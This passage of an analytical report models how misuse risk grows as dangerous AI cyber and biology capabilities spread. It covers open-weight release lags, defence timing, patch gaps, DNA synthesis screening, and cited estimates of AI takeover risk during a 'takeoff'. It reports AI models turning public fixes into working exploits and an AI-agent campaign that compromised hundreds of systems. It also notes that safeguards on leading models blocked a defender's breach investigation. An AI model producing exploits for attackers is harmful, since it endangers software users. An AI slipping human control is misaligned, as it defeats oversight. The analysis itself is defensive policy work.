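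A run of serious software flaws followed in October 2026, which some security specialists called "Black October". The worst two were in PHP, a programming language that much of the web depends on. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that two security teams found them independently with the help of closed models. An audit had found one of them in 2024, but the maintainers set it aside, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it. News of the flaws leaked, and attackers were already exploiting them when the fix came out.

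*‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) presents the month's incidents as proof that AI has given attackers an edge. *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes growing worries about a "hackpocalypse" that could disable large parts of the internet. Silcock reports that others think the PHP flaws were overblown because AI-written exploits often depend on unrealistic assumptions.

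The wave is weaker evidence about the speed of spread than either side implies. Professionals with closed models found the PHP flaws, so the discoveries don't show how many people can do the same with a downloaded model. A count of disclosed flaws also measures defenders' work as much as attackers'. The quick exploitation does show that some attackers can act on a leak almost at once.

Lambert's argument applies more directly to open-weight models. Shortly before the wave, Lambert wrote that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, and concluded that an open release of Mythos in April would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". After the wave, Lambert largely stood by this but was "nervous about it".

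A month is too short for this test. With a lag of half a year, a midpoint at year 2 and a steepness of 2, about 6% of the eventual pool would be capable a month after the weights came out. If the midpoint were at release, about 55% would be. The quiet month therefore counts against an instant jump in the pool, but it can't distinguish a slow spread from a small ceiling or a low per-actor rate. For a catastrophe with a peak hazard of 0.01 per year, a month without one would be almost no evidence about the spread, since even with the capability fully spread, fewer than 1 in 1,000 months would have one.

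### What could lengthen the lag

Open-weight developers need chips to train their models, and Chinese companies have been renting advanced ones in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to those rented chips (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

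Suppose Moonshot were the only open-weight developer that mattered and it released models every twelve months instead of every six. If a capability became achievable at a random moment, the average wait for the next release would rise from three months to six. The longer interval alone would therefore add about three months to the lag, and slower research would add more. Rival developers with better access to chips would reduce the effect. The rule is a few weeks old, so there are no measurements of its effect yet, and it does not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

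Closed developers may also be able to lengthen the lag by restricting *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness on cyber exploits. Access to the strongest cyber models has been limited, so Moonshot may have had few of their outputs to train on. Z.ai or Moonshot could also lengthen the lag by choosing to keep its best model closed, even if no rule required it. A theft of weights, or an open release by a leading American company, could cut the lag to almost nothing.

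### Converting a lag into a midpoint

If the window starts when a closed model reaches the dangerous level, the midpoint is

m = release lag + time from release to practical use

The second part is how long after the release the median member of the eventual pool becomes capable. The links can overlap, since people may learn the skills while they wait for cheaper hardware, so adding up a separate delay for every link would overestimate this time.

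For a cyber capability, a measured lag of half a year plus one and a half years to practical use puts the midpoint at year 2. The year and a half is a judgement that allows up to half a year for hardware and about a year for tools, skill and habit to reach the typical actor. A reasonable range is half a year to four years. The low end assumes that most people follow the early adopters almost immediately, and the high end assumes that they change their methods only when the old ones stop working. The table applies these ranges to the running example, with a steepness of 2.

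| Release lag | Time to practical use | Midpoint | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 years | 1.5 years | Year 1.75 | 7.9% |
| 0.5 years | 1.5 years | Year 2 | 7.7% |
| 1 year | 1.5 years | Year 2.5 | 7.2% |
| 0.5 years | 0.5 years | Year 1 | 8.5% |
| 0.5 years | 4 years | Year 4.5 | 5.4% |
| 0.5 years | 6.5 years | Year 7 | 3.0% |

Varying the lag across its whole plausible range changes the ten-year risk by less than one percentage point. Varying the time to practical use changes it by about three points in the cyber cases, and by more if biology takes as long as the last row assumes. The half-year lag in that row is also an assumption, because it comes from AISI's cyber results, which AISI warns against applying to other capabilities. A chip rule that lengthened the lag by a year would lower the central estimate from 7.7% to 6.8%.

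The estimate also depends on the starting date. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so for a window that opens in December 2026, eight months of the two years have already passed and the midpoint falls 1.3 years into the window. If no model has yet reached the dangerous level, the estimator has to add the expected wait until one does. For biology, that wait could be the largest of the three parts or could already be over, depending on how much today's models would help a novice in the laboratory. A trial like Hong and colleagues', run with late-2026 models, would help to settle which.

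## Adding defences that arrive over time

In the estimates so far, the hazard rises and then stays up. If the capability spreads suddenly at year 2, the hazard in the running example stays at its peak of 0.01 per year for the other eight years, and the ten-year risk is 7.7%. Defences lower the hazard only from the date when people are using them, and usually only in part. An estimator therefore needs the defence date, d, and the share of the hazard that the defence blocks, c.

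The hazard is pK between m and d, and (1 − c)pK after d. Adding up the two stretches gives

H(T) = pK[(T − m) − c(T − d)]

Here T − m is how long the capability has been widespread by the end of the window, and T − d is how long the defences have been working. The formula applies when the defences arrive after the capability has spread and before the window closes. Defences that are ready before the capability spreads block their share from the start, so H(T) = (1 − c)pK(T − m). Defences that arrive after the window closes don't reduce the risk within it.

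### The gap part and the residual part

Rearranging the formula splits the total in two:

H(T) = c × pK × (d − m) + (1 − c) × pK × (T − m)

The first term is the *gap part*, the hazard that the defences would have blocked if they had been in use as soon as the capability spread. It depends on the defence lag, d − m. The second term is the *residual part*, the hazard that the defences would not have blocked however early they arrived.

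Suppose defences arrive at year 5 and block 80% of the hazard. The gap part is 0.8 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.024 and the residual part is 0.2 × 0.01 × 8 = 0.016. The cumulative hazard is 0.040, which gives a ten-year risk of 3.9%, about half the risk without defences. Adding three years at 0.01 and five at 0.002 gives the same total. The gap part is less than the 0.03 that builds up before year 5, because a fifth of that hazard would have got through even if the defences had been in place from the start.

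| Defence date | Share blocked | Gap part | Residual part | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0.080 | 7.7% |
| Year 3 | 80% | 0.008 | 0.016 | 2.4% |
| Year 5 | 80% | 0.024 | 0.016 | 3.9% |
| Year 8 | 80% | 0.048 | 0.016 | 6.2% |
| Year 5 | 50% | 0.015 | 0.040 | 5.4% |
| Year 5 | 95% | 0.029 | 0.004 | 3.2% |

With 80% blocked, each year of delay adds 0.008 to the cumulative hazard. Bringing the defences forward from year 5 to year 3 lowers the risk more than raising the share they block from 80% to 95%.

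A longer window changes the balance. The gap part stays at 0.024 once the defences are in use, while the residual part grows by 0.002 every year. The two are equal when 0.002 × (T − 2) = 0.024, which is at T = 14. Beyond that point, the final effectiveness of the defences accounts for more of the risk than their speed does. In general, the crossover comes at

T = m + (d − m) × c/(1 − c)

If the defences block only half the hazard, the two parts are equal at year 5. If they block 95%, the residual part is the smaller of the two until year 59.

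A stronger defence still helps only from the day it arrives, so the choice between faster and stronger defences depends on how many years are counted. Removing the whole three-year lag would lower cumulative risk by 0.024. Blocking everything from year 5 onwards would lower it by 0.002 for each year after that, which adds up to 0.010 by year 10 and doesn't match the 0.024 until year 17.

### Assigning a date and a share

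The simplifying assumption of sudden spread has little effect on the result here. With the fast logistic curve (midpoint at year 2, steepness 2), the undefended hazard adds up to 0.0799 over ten years, of which 0.0500 falls after year 5. Blocking 80% of that later portion leaves 0.0399 and a risk of 3.9%, the same as with sudden spread. For any curve, the remaining hazard is the undefended total minus the blocked share of the hazard that builds up after the defence date.

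Defences rarely start on one day. If protection spreads evenly between years 3 and 7, the cumulative hazard is the same as if it had all arrived at year 5, so d is the average date at which protection takes effect. Using the median date instead can understate the risk. Suppose nine in ten of the systems at risk get protection at year 3 and the rest still have none at year 10. The median date is year 3, which would give a risk of 2.4%. If we count the last tenth as protected at year 10, the average date is year 3.7 and the risk is 2.9%.

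Even this assumes that attackers are as likely to choose a protected target as an unprotected one. If they can tell the two apart and any target will do, protecting nine targets out of ten may reduce the hazard by far less than 90%.

When several defences work together, the shares of attacks that get past them multiply. If one blocks 60% of attacks and another blocks half of the rest, together they block 80%. If both stop the same attacks, the second adds nothing. With the first in use from year 3 and the second from year 7, the risk in the running example is 3.1%. This is lower than the 3.9% for a single 80% defence from year 5, because most of the blocking starts at year 3.

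Published estimates tend to give the share of risk that defences would remove, but not when the defences would arrive. For example, the 0.4% that experts gave the Forecasting Research Institute is for a world where safeguards are already in place.

### The race to deploy first

AI developers sometimes try to shorten the defence lag by giving selected defenders a model before anybody else. Commey calculates how likely such a head start is to succeed. The calculation uses three quantities:

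- μ (mu), the rate at which the selected defenders put protection into use, so that deployment takes 1/μ years on average
- λ (lambda), the rate at which sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute for the model, so that their average wait is 1/λ years
- τ (tau), the number of years between the defenders' early access and the public release

Both waiting times are random and exponentially distributed. The head start succeeds if the defenders finish before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The chance density of deployment at time t is μ exp(−μt), and the chance that the adversaries still have nothing is exp(−λt). Multiplying these and adding up from zero to τ gives

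Chance of deploying first = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's worked example, μ is 0.5, λ is 4 and the window is one year. Defenders therefore need two years on average, and adversaries three months. The first factor is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111. The second is 1 − exp(−4.5), or 0.989. Their product is 0.110, so the defenders have an 11% chance of deploying first.

Extending the window forever raises this only to 1/9, or 11.1%. A longer window postpones the public release, but the adversaries in the example don't wait for the release. One side or the other has finished within a year in 99% of cases, so extra time after that changes little. Halving the defenders' average deployment time from two years to one nearly doubles their chance.

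| Defenders' average time | Adversaries' average time | Six-month window | One-year window | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 9.9% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| 1 year | 3 months | 18.4% | 19.9% | 20.0% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 49.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 59.6% | 70.2% | 72.5% |

The last row uses the paper's baseline rates, which are illustrative. Time helps more in that row because the adversaries are slow, but the second six months still help much less than the first.

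The formula also gives the average defence lag. Because the wait is exponential, defenders who lose the race still need another 1/μ years on average, however long they have already waited. If P is their chance of deploying first, the expected lag is (1 − P)/μ, counting a win as no lag. In the worked example, the lag is 0.89 × 2, or about 1.8 years. With a peak hazard of 0.01 and 80% blocked, this lag would contribute a gap part of 0.014. At the baseline rates with a one-year window, the lag is about six weeks and the gap part is below 0.001.

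An adversary's wait may be more predictable than an exponential distribution implies, for instance if the substitute is an open-weight model released half a year later. Defenders who need two years on average would then have a 22% chance of deploying in time, compared with 20% for an exponential wait with the same average. Assuming an exponential wait matters less than some of the omissions. Commey models one representative deployment and leaves out fixes that do not work, uneven adoption and leaks from the chosen recipients, all three of which would make the head start less valuable.

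### When restriction delays the wrong side

Keeping a model closed slows everyone who lacks another route to the same capability, including defenders the developer did not select. Commey measures each side's access by the time it can expect to have a substitute, giving less weight to later years. This discounted time is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)), where λ is the rate at which that side finds a substitute and ρ (rho) is the discount rate. It rises with λ, so restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more access than defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster.

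At the paper's baseline, adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years for access and defenders wait 1.43 years. With a discount rate of 0.35 per year, the adversaries' access is worth 2.09 discounted years and the defenders' is worth 1.90.

If a group finds substitutes for the model at rate λ, it still lacks one after t years of restriction with probability exp(−λt). An immediate open release would have raised its expected capability at that point by the same amount. If the model is equally useful to adversaries and defenders, release adds more for whichever group finds substitutes more slowly, which can be the adversaries. In one of the paper's cases, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at 1.5, so after one year release adds 0.82 units of expected capability for adversaries and only 0.22 for defenders.

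Neither result settles whether a developer should release a model. If the capability is five times as useful for attack as for defence, a release can help attackers more than defenders, even when attackers find substitutes much faster. A release also cannot be undone. Opportunistic attackers would gain almost the full capability from it, because they have little chance of stealing or rebuilding a closed model. They are also the people most likely to add to the number of attackers.

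Commey shows that, in a simplified version of the model, there may be a threshold speed of adversary substitution above which open release does less harm than control. But severe opportunistic misuse or great harm from irreversibility can remove the threshold, making control better at every speed. Large benefits from open access can have the opposite effect. In Commey's numerical runs, each release policy is best under some assumptions.

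Restrictions have hindered a defender in at least one case. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after safeguards on leading American models, which were meant to stop attackers, blocked the work. A single incident doesn't show how often this happens, and a developer can sometimes solve the problem by approving known defenders instead of releasing the weights.

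### From a published fix to a protected user

Software users remain exposed to a flaw until they install the fix, and in the meantime the published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers. Security specialists call this interval the *patch gap*.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports how long GLM-5.3 took to produce its $1,000 Firefox exploits from fixes that the browser's developer had published but not yet shipped to users. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took 12. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, though Ament and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger models. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attack or defence overall.

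Both browsers now ship updates every week, so a fix that becomes public just after one release can take days to reach users, while an attacker needs less than two days to exploit the flaw. Until people install the fix, its publication can raise the hazard they face. The defence date should therefore be the date of installation, because using the date when a developer finds or fixes the flaw makes the gap part too small.

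Fixes for most software take longer to reach users. Anthropic ran similar tests on its own models in June 2026 and chose Firefox partly because it downloads fixes automatically, which makes it close to the best case for defenders. Updating a hospital device or a factory controller may require an engineer and a planned shutdown. Anthropic concluded that anyone in the patch gap faced a much larger threat than before and urged defenders to install fixes faster.

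Attackers have already moved this fast outside the laboratory. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, first broke in within four hours and compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. Defenders who installed fixes once a week would have been too late to stop the first of these attacks.

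### When AI speeds up both sides

The risk may change even if AI helps attackers and defenders equally. Two groups of researchers have used queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to show why.

In Cosandal and colleagues' model, new flaws keep appearing in a system. Defenders have to discover each flaw before it can join a queue for patching. Meanwhile, the flaw attracts attackers, who draw in others. Each attacker exploits it once and leaves. The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the group of attackers grows at a lower rate than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the patching capacity they have left after keeping up with new arrivals.

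At the model's baseline, each active attacker draws in others at a rate of 0.40 and leaves at a rate of 0.25, for net growth of 0.15. Doubling the attackers' ability to attract others raises net growth to 0.55 (0.80 − 0.25), more than triple the baseline, while the defenders' discovery rate only doubles. Spare patching capacity works much better, because the number of new flaws stays the same.

The first two columns of figures below show the published cases. The last two apply the same formula to different assumptions about what AI speeds up.

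| | Baseline | Attack and defence doubled | Attackers also leave twice as fast | New flaws also appear twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' net growth | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Discovery by defenders | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | Unbounded | About 7 | 34 |

A few flaws stay undiscovered for so long, and attract so many attackers, that the average is unbounded, even though attackers don't exploit every flaw without end. Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which attackers lose interest over time, which keeps the average finite.

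The published result shows that equal help for attackers and defenders may not cancel out, but it does not show that attackers will win. If AI also makes attackers finish and move on twice as fast, the average falls from 34 to about 7. If every process in the model runs twice as fast, including the appearance of new flaws, events simply happen sooner and the average returns to 34. The result therefore depends on which steps AI speeds up, and the rates in the example do not come from measurements of real attackers.

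The finding about bottlenecks is more general. Patching limits the defence in the baseline case, but discovery limits it when both sides double. Cosandal and colleagues prove that, with a fixed budget for the discovery and patching rates, defenders minimise exploits by making the discovery rate equal to spare patching capacity. A programme such as Glasswing, which helps defenders find flaws, shortens the defence lag if discovery is the slow step, but may mostly lengthen the queue for patches if patching is.

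Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, using a different model in which flaws wait in a queue until somebody patches or exploits them. A larger backlog spreads the defenders' effort more thinly and gives attackers more targets. Even when AI speeds up both sides equally, the rate of successful exploits can rise by a larger factor than the speed-up.

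They compared their model with a record of more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software. The patching times were heavy-tailed, meaning that a few flaws stayed open far longer than the typical one. With such a distribution, the median patching time makes defences seem to arrive earlier than they do. In simulations based on the same record, a policy that shifted effort as the backlog changed cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90% without a larger budget.

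Both models count exploits, most of which cause no catastrophe, so an estimator can't multiply the peak hazard of a severe attack by the growth in exploits. The models' results can help in choosing the date and the share to assume for software defences.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biological defences work on a different schedule. One of the main proposals is synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA and RNA to order check the sequence and the customer before shipping. The share of attacks it blocks depends on how many suppliers take part, how many dangerous orders they catch and whether an attacker needs to place such an order.

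Much of the screening so far has been voluntary. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen, has long put its share of the world's gene-synthesis capacity at about 80%. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not oblige every supplier to screen every customer. In May 2025, a presidential order told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The defence date should be when suppliers actually screen under whichever version is in force, rather than when the revision was ordered or the new rule is published.

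When screening covers 80% of the market, c can be well below 0.8. Suppose 80% of equally sized suppliers screen their orders and catch 90% of the dangerous ones. Attackers who choose a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time. If half of the attackers know which suppliers do not screen and use those instead, the share blocked falls to 36%. A legal requirement to screen can therefore block many more attacks than the increase in market coverage suggests, because it extends screening to the last suppliers without it, which are the ones a careful attacker would choose.

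Unlike a restriction on AI models, screening still works after somebody has downloaded the weights. It can also be in place before AI spreads the capability. In the running example, a defence that blocked 36% of the hazard from the start would have no gap part and would lower the ten-year risk from 7.7% to 5.0%, only slightly below the risk with a defence that blocks half the hazard from year 5.

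### Who adopts AI faster

AI can help defenders, but they may not use it in time. The security researcher Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, expects that they will. Defenders far outnumber attackers and own far more of the specialised chips that run AI. They also control the software under attack, so they can search it for flaws before release. Saxe also argues that defenders have more reason to hurry than attackers, because defenders are already losing, whereas a skilled and well-funded team of attackers can break into almost any organisation without AI.

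Saxe also notes that by July 2026, AI tools for deceiving people had been available for a few years without transforming attackers' operations. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe adds that defenders had been fixing flaws found with the best AI models far faster than attackers had exploited new ones.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks institutions are too slow for this to work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports his comparison of a ransomware crew, which can change its tactics in a week, with a hospital, which cannot. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, disagrees and says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated and says the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly.

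Part of this disagreement is about which defenders matter. The advantages Saxe describes belong mainly to the companies that write software and run large networks. A hospital that buys the software has few chips and little control over the code. Saxe's list of what lets attackers into most networks includes old software with known flaws, exposed administration pages and logins without two-factor authentication. Organisations could have fixed these problems years before AI made them more urgent, but many did not, which is evidence for Papadatos's view.

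The argument that AI adds little to the hazard from skilled attackers if they can already break in anywhere is also weaker for cumulative risk. The pool of capable attackers grows mostly through people who are not yet capable, and AI could make a large difference for them.

Governments may be slow too. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. It also reports that political infighting in Washington and industry confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

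Saxe wrote before the wave of software flaws in October 2026. Afterwards, Lambert cited a Wall Street Journal report that the wave had strained the specialists who respond to cyberattacks, and thought this looked like "the system working". That could be right, since more people were working on fixes and a sudden rise in discoveries would strain even a healthy system. But in a queueing model, strain also means that there is little spare patching capacity, so further discoveries lengthen the wait for every fix. The length of the queue over the following months would help to show whether the system was coping.

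Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, expects attackers to gain first and defenders to come out ahead later. According to Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026), he said in a keynote on 24 June 2026 that advanced cyber capabilities could reach open-weight models within 7 to 10 months, and that a "permanent defender advantage" could follow. The article gives no date for that advantage. In the original abstract on the conference's website, Clinton (2026) puts the world "2–5 years" from software that no longer ships with security bugs, because by then every software company would check its code with a model as capable as Mythos.

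According to the abstract, the advantage also depends on keeping that model's weights secret, and a leak would reverse it overnight. But open-weight models are expected to have similar abilities within 10 months. For the advantage to last beyond that, defenders would have to keep using better models than attackers can download, or fix most of the serious flaws before the gap closes. Anthropic sells closed models to defenders, so it has a commercial interest in the view that the advantage depends on secret weights.

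Clinton's range still gives useful defence dates. Suppose the capability spreads at year 2 and the defences block 80% of the hazard. The running example's ten-year risk is then 1.6% if the defences are in use by year 2, and 3.9% if they arrive at year 5. Both figures are based on the assumption that users are safe as soon as companies stop shipping flawed software. But older programs will remain in use, and if replacing or repairing them takes two more years on average, the later date moves from year 5 to year 7 and the risk rises to 5.4%.

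## Choosing the window and comparing figures given for different windows

Most of the totals so far cover ten years. How fast the capability spreads can determine almost the whole result over a shorter window, but it hardly matters over a much longer one. The table compares the running example's fast logistic curve (midpoint at year 2, steepness 2) with its slow one (midpoint at year 7, steepness 1), with no new defences. Exposure is the cumulative hazard divided by the peak hazard, so one year of exposure is equivalent to one year with the capability fully spread.

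| Window | Risk, fast | Risk, slow | Ratio | Exposure, fast | Exposure, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.05% | 0.017% | about 60 | 1.05 years | 0.02 years |
| 10 years | 7.7% | 3.0% | 2.6 | 8 years | 3 years |
| 30 years | 24.4% | 20.5% | 1.2 | 28 years | 23 years |

Both curves level off at the same ceiling, so from about year 10 they add hazard at the same rate, and the slow curve's cumulative exposure stays five years below the fast curve's. That gap is 62% of the fast curve's exposure over ten years but only 18% over 30. Over three years, the fast curve accumulates about one year of exposure, and the slow curve, with its later midpoint, accumulates almost none.

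The ratio of 60 is much less reliable than the other two, because the slow curve's three-year figure comes entirely from its early tail. With a steepness of 0.5 instead of 1, the slow curve's three-year risk is 0.19% and the ratio falls to about 5. The three-year risk of 0.017% can also mislead readers about later years, because the hazard on the slow curve rises from about 0.0002 per year at year 3 to 0.0095 at year 10. A figure for a short window is more useful if it comes with the hazard rate at the end of that window.

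The right length for the window depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to bring forward next year's software upgrades needs a window of a year or two. A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs a much longer one, because people will have the weights permanently.

### Postponing the risk and preventing it

The slow curve reaches 7.7% by year 15, and the fast curve reaches it by year 10. A five-year delay lowers the risk for any fixed end date, but by itself it only moves the same path five years later. If the hazard stayed at 0.01 per year forever, the event would eventually happen on either curve.

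The delay still has value, since it gives people five more years with little danger. But it lowers the eventual risk only if somebody uses the time for defence, or if the danger ends at a date that the delay does not move.

Whether the extra time helps defence depends on what prompts the defenders to act. Suppose they follow a fixed schedule and block 80% of the hazard from year 5, whenever the capability arrives. The ten-year risk is then 3.9% on the fast curve and 0.7% on the slow one, where the defences start before most of the spread. The delay permanently removes nearly all of the gap part of the cumulative hazard, which is 0.024. It also postpones the residual hazard by five years, which lowers the total by another 0.010 if the end date stays fixed.

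If the defenders start only when the capability has spread, and always need three years, a five-year delay in its spread moves the defence date from year 5 to year 10. The cumulative risk still reaches 3.9% by year 15, so the delay doesn't reduce it. Similarly, the PHP maintainers who set aside a flaw in 2024 had about two years before attackers used it, but the fix still came too late.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a reason to gain time early. In its model, a technology can change from harmful to safe at a rate that falls as its use expands, so mitigation is easiest while its use is limited. For misuse, those are the years when few people have the capability to cause harm. But gaining time helps little if determined attackers do not have to wait. Commey proves that, if waiting has any downside, the best length for a head start shrinks towards zero as adversaries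 find substitutes faster.

A delay can also postpone the end of the danger. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner that faster economic growth may lower total existential risk even while it raises the annual risk, because a richer society would spend heavily on safety sooner. Any hazard can add up to less at a higher annual rate if it ends soon enough. For example, a hazard of 0.01 per year for ten years adds up to 0.10, while 0.005 per year for 25 years adds up to 0.125.

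*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligent AI by a year would lower the risk from AI by about 1% and add only 0.0001% of natural risk, from asteroids and similar dangers that such an AI might prevent. On those figures, waiting is clearly better. The case for waiting is weaker if the danger that continues during the delay is misuse. At a peak hazard of 0.01 per year, a year without better defences adds about 1%, or 10,000 times the natural risk, although the catastrophe in the running example need not be as severe as extinction. A general slowdown in AI would therefore add significant misuse risk if it held back defences against a capability that had already spread.

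### State hazard and step hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between state risks and step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in a situation and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid strike is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes.

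*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this to the pace of AI development. The paper models loss of human control over AI, not misuse. State hazard is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties, and its total depends on how far capability advances. Slower progress means more months at each capability level, which increases total state hazard but doesn't change total step hazard.

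In this model, a pause pays mainly through safety research, which reduces both hazards for all later models. If the lab afterwards develops at the same pace as it otherwise would have, another month of pause is worthwhile when

m × A > w

Here m is the proportional reduction in later hazard from a month of research, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard during a pause. At the start of Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so a one-month pause lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.117. Near the end, the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains ahead, so a pause raises cumulative hazard. If research achieves nothing, m is zero and a pause only adds hazard.

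These values are not measurements. Gan takes the main ones from *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), in which AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, proposes ways to slow AI development. Its worked example uses a 75% chance of AI takeover during an 18-month "takeoff", the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything.

The idea of state hazard applies easily to misuse. The core model contains only state hazard, since each capable actor adds p to the total for every year it has the capability.

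People who seek a capability in order to use it soon afterwards create a risk that partly resembles step hazard. Each newcomer adds a one-off hazard, so the total depends on how many arrive rather than how fast. Suppose these hazards total 0.02 for the full pool. By year 10, they have added 0.020 on the fast curve and 0.019 on the slow one. Slower spread barely changes this part of the risk once the spread is over, so reducing it requires defences that are in place before the newcomers are ready to act.

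Gan's main results count hazard only until the takeoff finishes, on the assumption that an AI still under control can then help to make its successors safe. Misuse has no equivalent endpoint, because its hazard peaks when a capability has finished spreading. This difference can reverse the effect of a slowdown. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan shows that slower development adds exposure when there is a constant state hazard and no step hazard, because the takeoff lasts longer and the window closes only when it finishes. Over a window fixed at ten years, slower spread of a dangerous capability reduces exposure, because people have it for fewer of those years.

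Where the window ends also affects how effective a policy looks. In Gan's simulations, a ceiling on the monthly hazard lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10.5 percentage points if the danger ends with the takeoff, and by 52.3 points if state hazard continues afterwards. Gan holds the risk without any policy at 75% in both cases. Safety knowledge gained late in the takeoff is worth much more if it also protects the years that follow. Misuse more closely resembles the case with a continuing hazard.

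When a lab pauses, its step hazard stops and its state hazard continues at a fixed level of capability, but other people can still acquire capabilities that already exist. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a country that is six months behind the leader and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances. If the leader halted, that country would catch up in 12 months. A pause can prevent new capability levels from appearing within the window, but it does little about misuse of those already spreading. In the earlier example with midpoints at years 2, 5 and 8, keeping out the second and third levels would lower the ten-year cumulative hazard from 0.15 to 0.08. The remaining 0.08 comes from the first level, which the pause does not affect.

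### Comparing two published figures

To compare figures for different windows, an estimator can take the following steps:

1. Check that both describe the same event, with the same severity threshold and the same actors.
2. Write down each start date and end date, and anything the figure takes for granted, such as a capability that already exists.
3. Convert each probability P to a cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − P).
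4. Choose a shape for each hazard curve, and work out how much of the total falls within the period that both figures cover.
5. Convert those amounts back to probabilities.

The hazard between two dates is the cumulative hazard at the later date minus that at the earlier one. On the fast curve, the cumulative hazard is 0.0105 by year 3 and 0.0799 by year 10, a difference of 0.0694. If nothing has happened by year 3, the risk over the remaining seven years is therefore 1 − exp(−0.0694), or 6.7%.

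Two forecasts of AI takeover show why the second step matters. The AI Futures Project gives an illustrative 75% over 18 months. In a September 2022 forecast that Gan cites, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk of takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100. The cumulative hazards are 1.39 and 0.29, a ratio of about five. Dividing each by the length of its window gives 0.92 and 0.0037 per year, a ratio of about 250.

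The ratio of annual rates is a very poor measure of how far the forecasters disagree. The 18 months begin only once AI can automate coding, and the 75% is conditional on nobody slowing development. Samotsvety's figure for 77 years also covers the time before that point, and it accounts for the chance that the point never comes and the chance of a slowdown. Somebody who accepted the 75% but thought such a takeoff only 50% likely this century would put the risk at about 37.5%, which is not far from Samotsvety's figure.

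Two forecasts for the same event and dates can give the same average hazard but disagree widely about when the risk is highest. A risk of 20% over 30 years corresponds to an average hazard of 0.0074 per year. The table shows four hazard curves, each scaled to give exactly 20% over the whole period.

| Shape of the hazard | First 3 years | First 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.2% | 7.2% | 20% |
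| Fast curve | 0.8% | 6.2% | 20% |
| Slow curve | 0.02% | 2.9% | 20% |
| Fast curve, 80% blocked from year 5 | 2.9% | 10.5% | 20% |

If the slow curve is right, the average rate overstates the risk about 130-fold for the first three years and 2.5-fold for the first ten. If defences cut the hazard after year 5, the average rate understates the early risk, because half of the 30-year hazard falls in the first decade. Two forecasters who both say 20% can therefore disagree widely about the risk in the next few years.

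### Years that nobody has estimated

A longer window also includes years for which there is no evidence. On the fast curve, 0.20 of the 30-year cumulative hazard of 0.28 comes after year 10. The 24.4% in the first table therefore depends mostly on the assumption that the hazard stays at 0.01 per year for two more decades, with no new defences or capabilities. The 30-year risk would be 11% if defences blocked 80% of the hazard from year 10, and 49% if new capabilities tripled the hazard from then.

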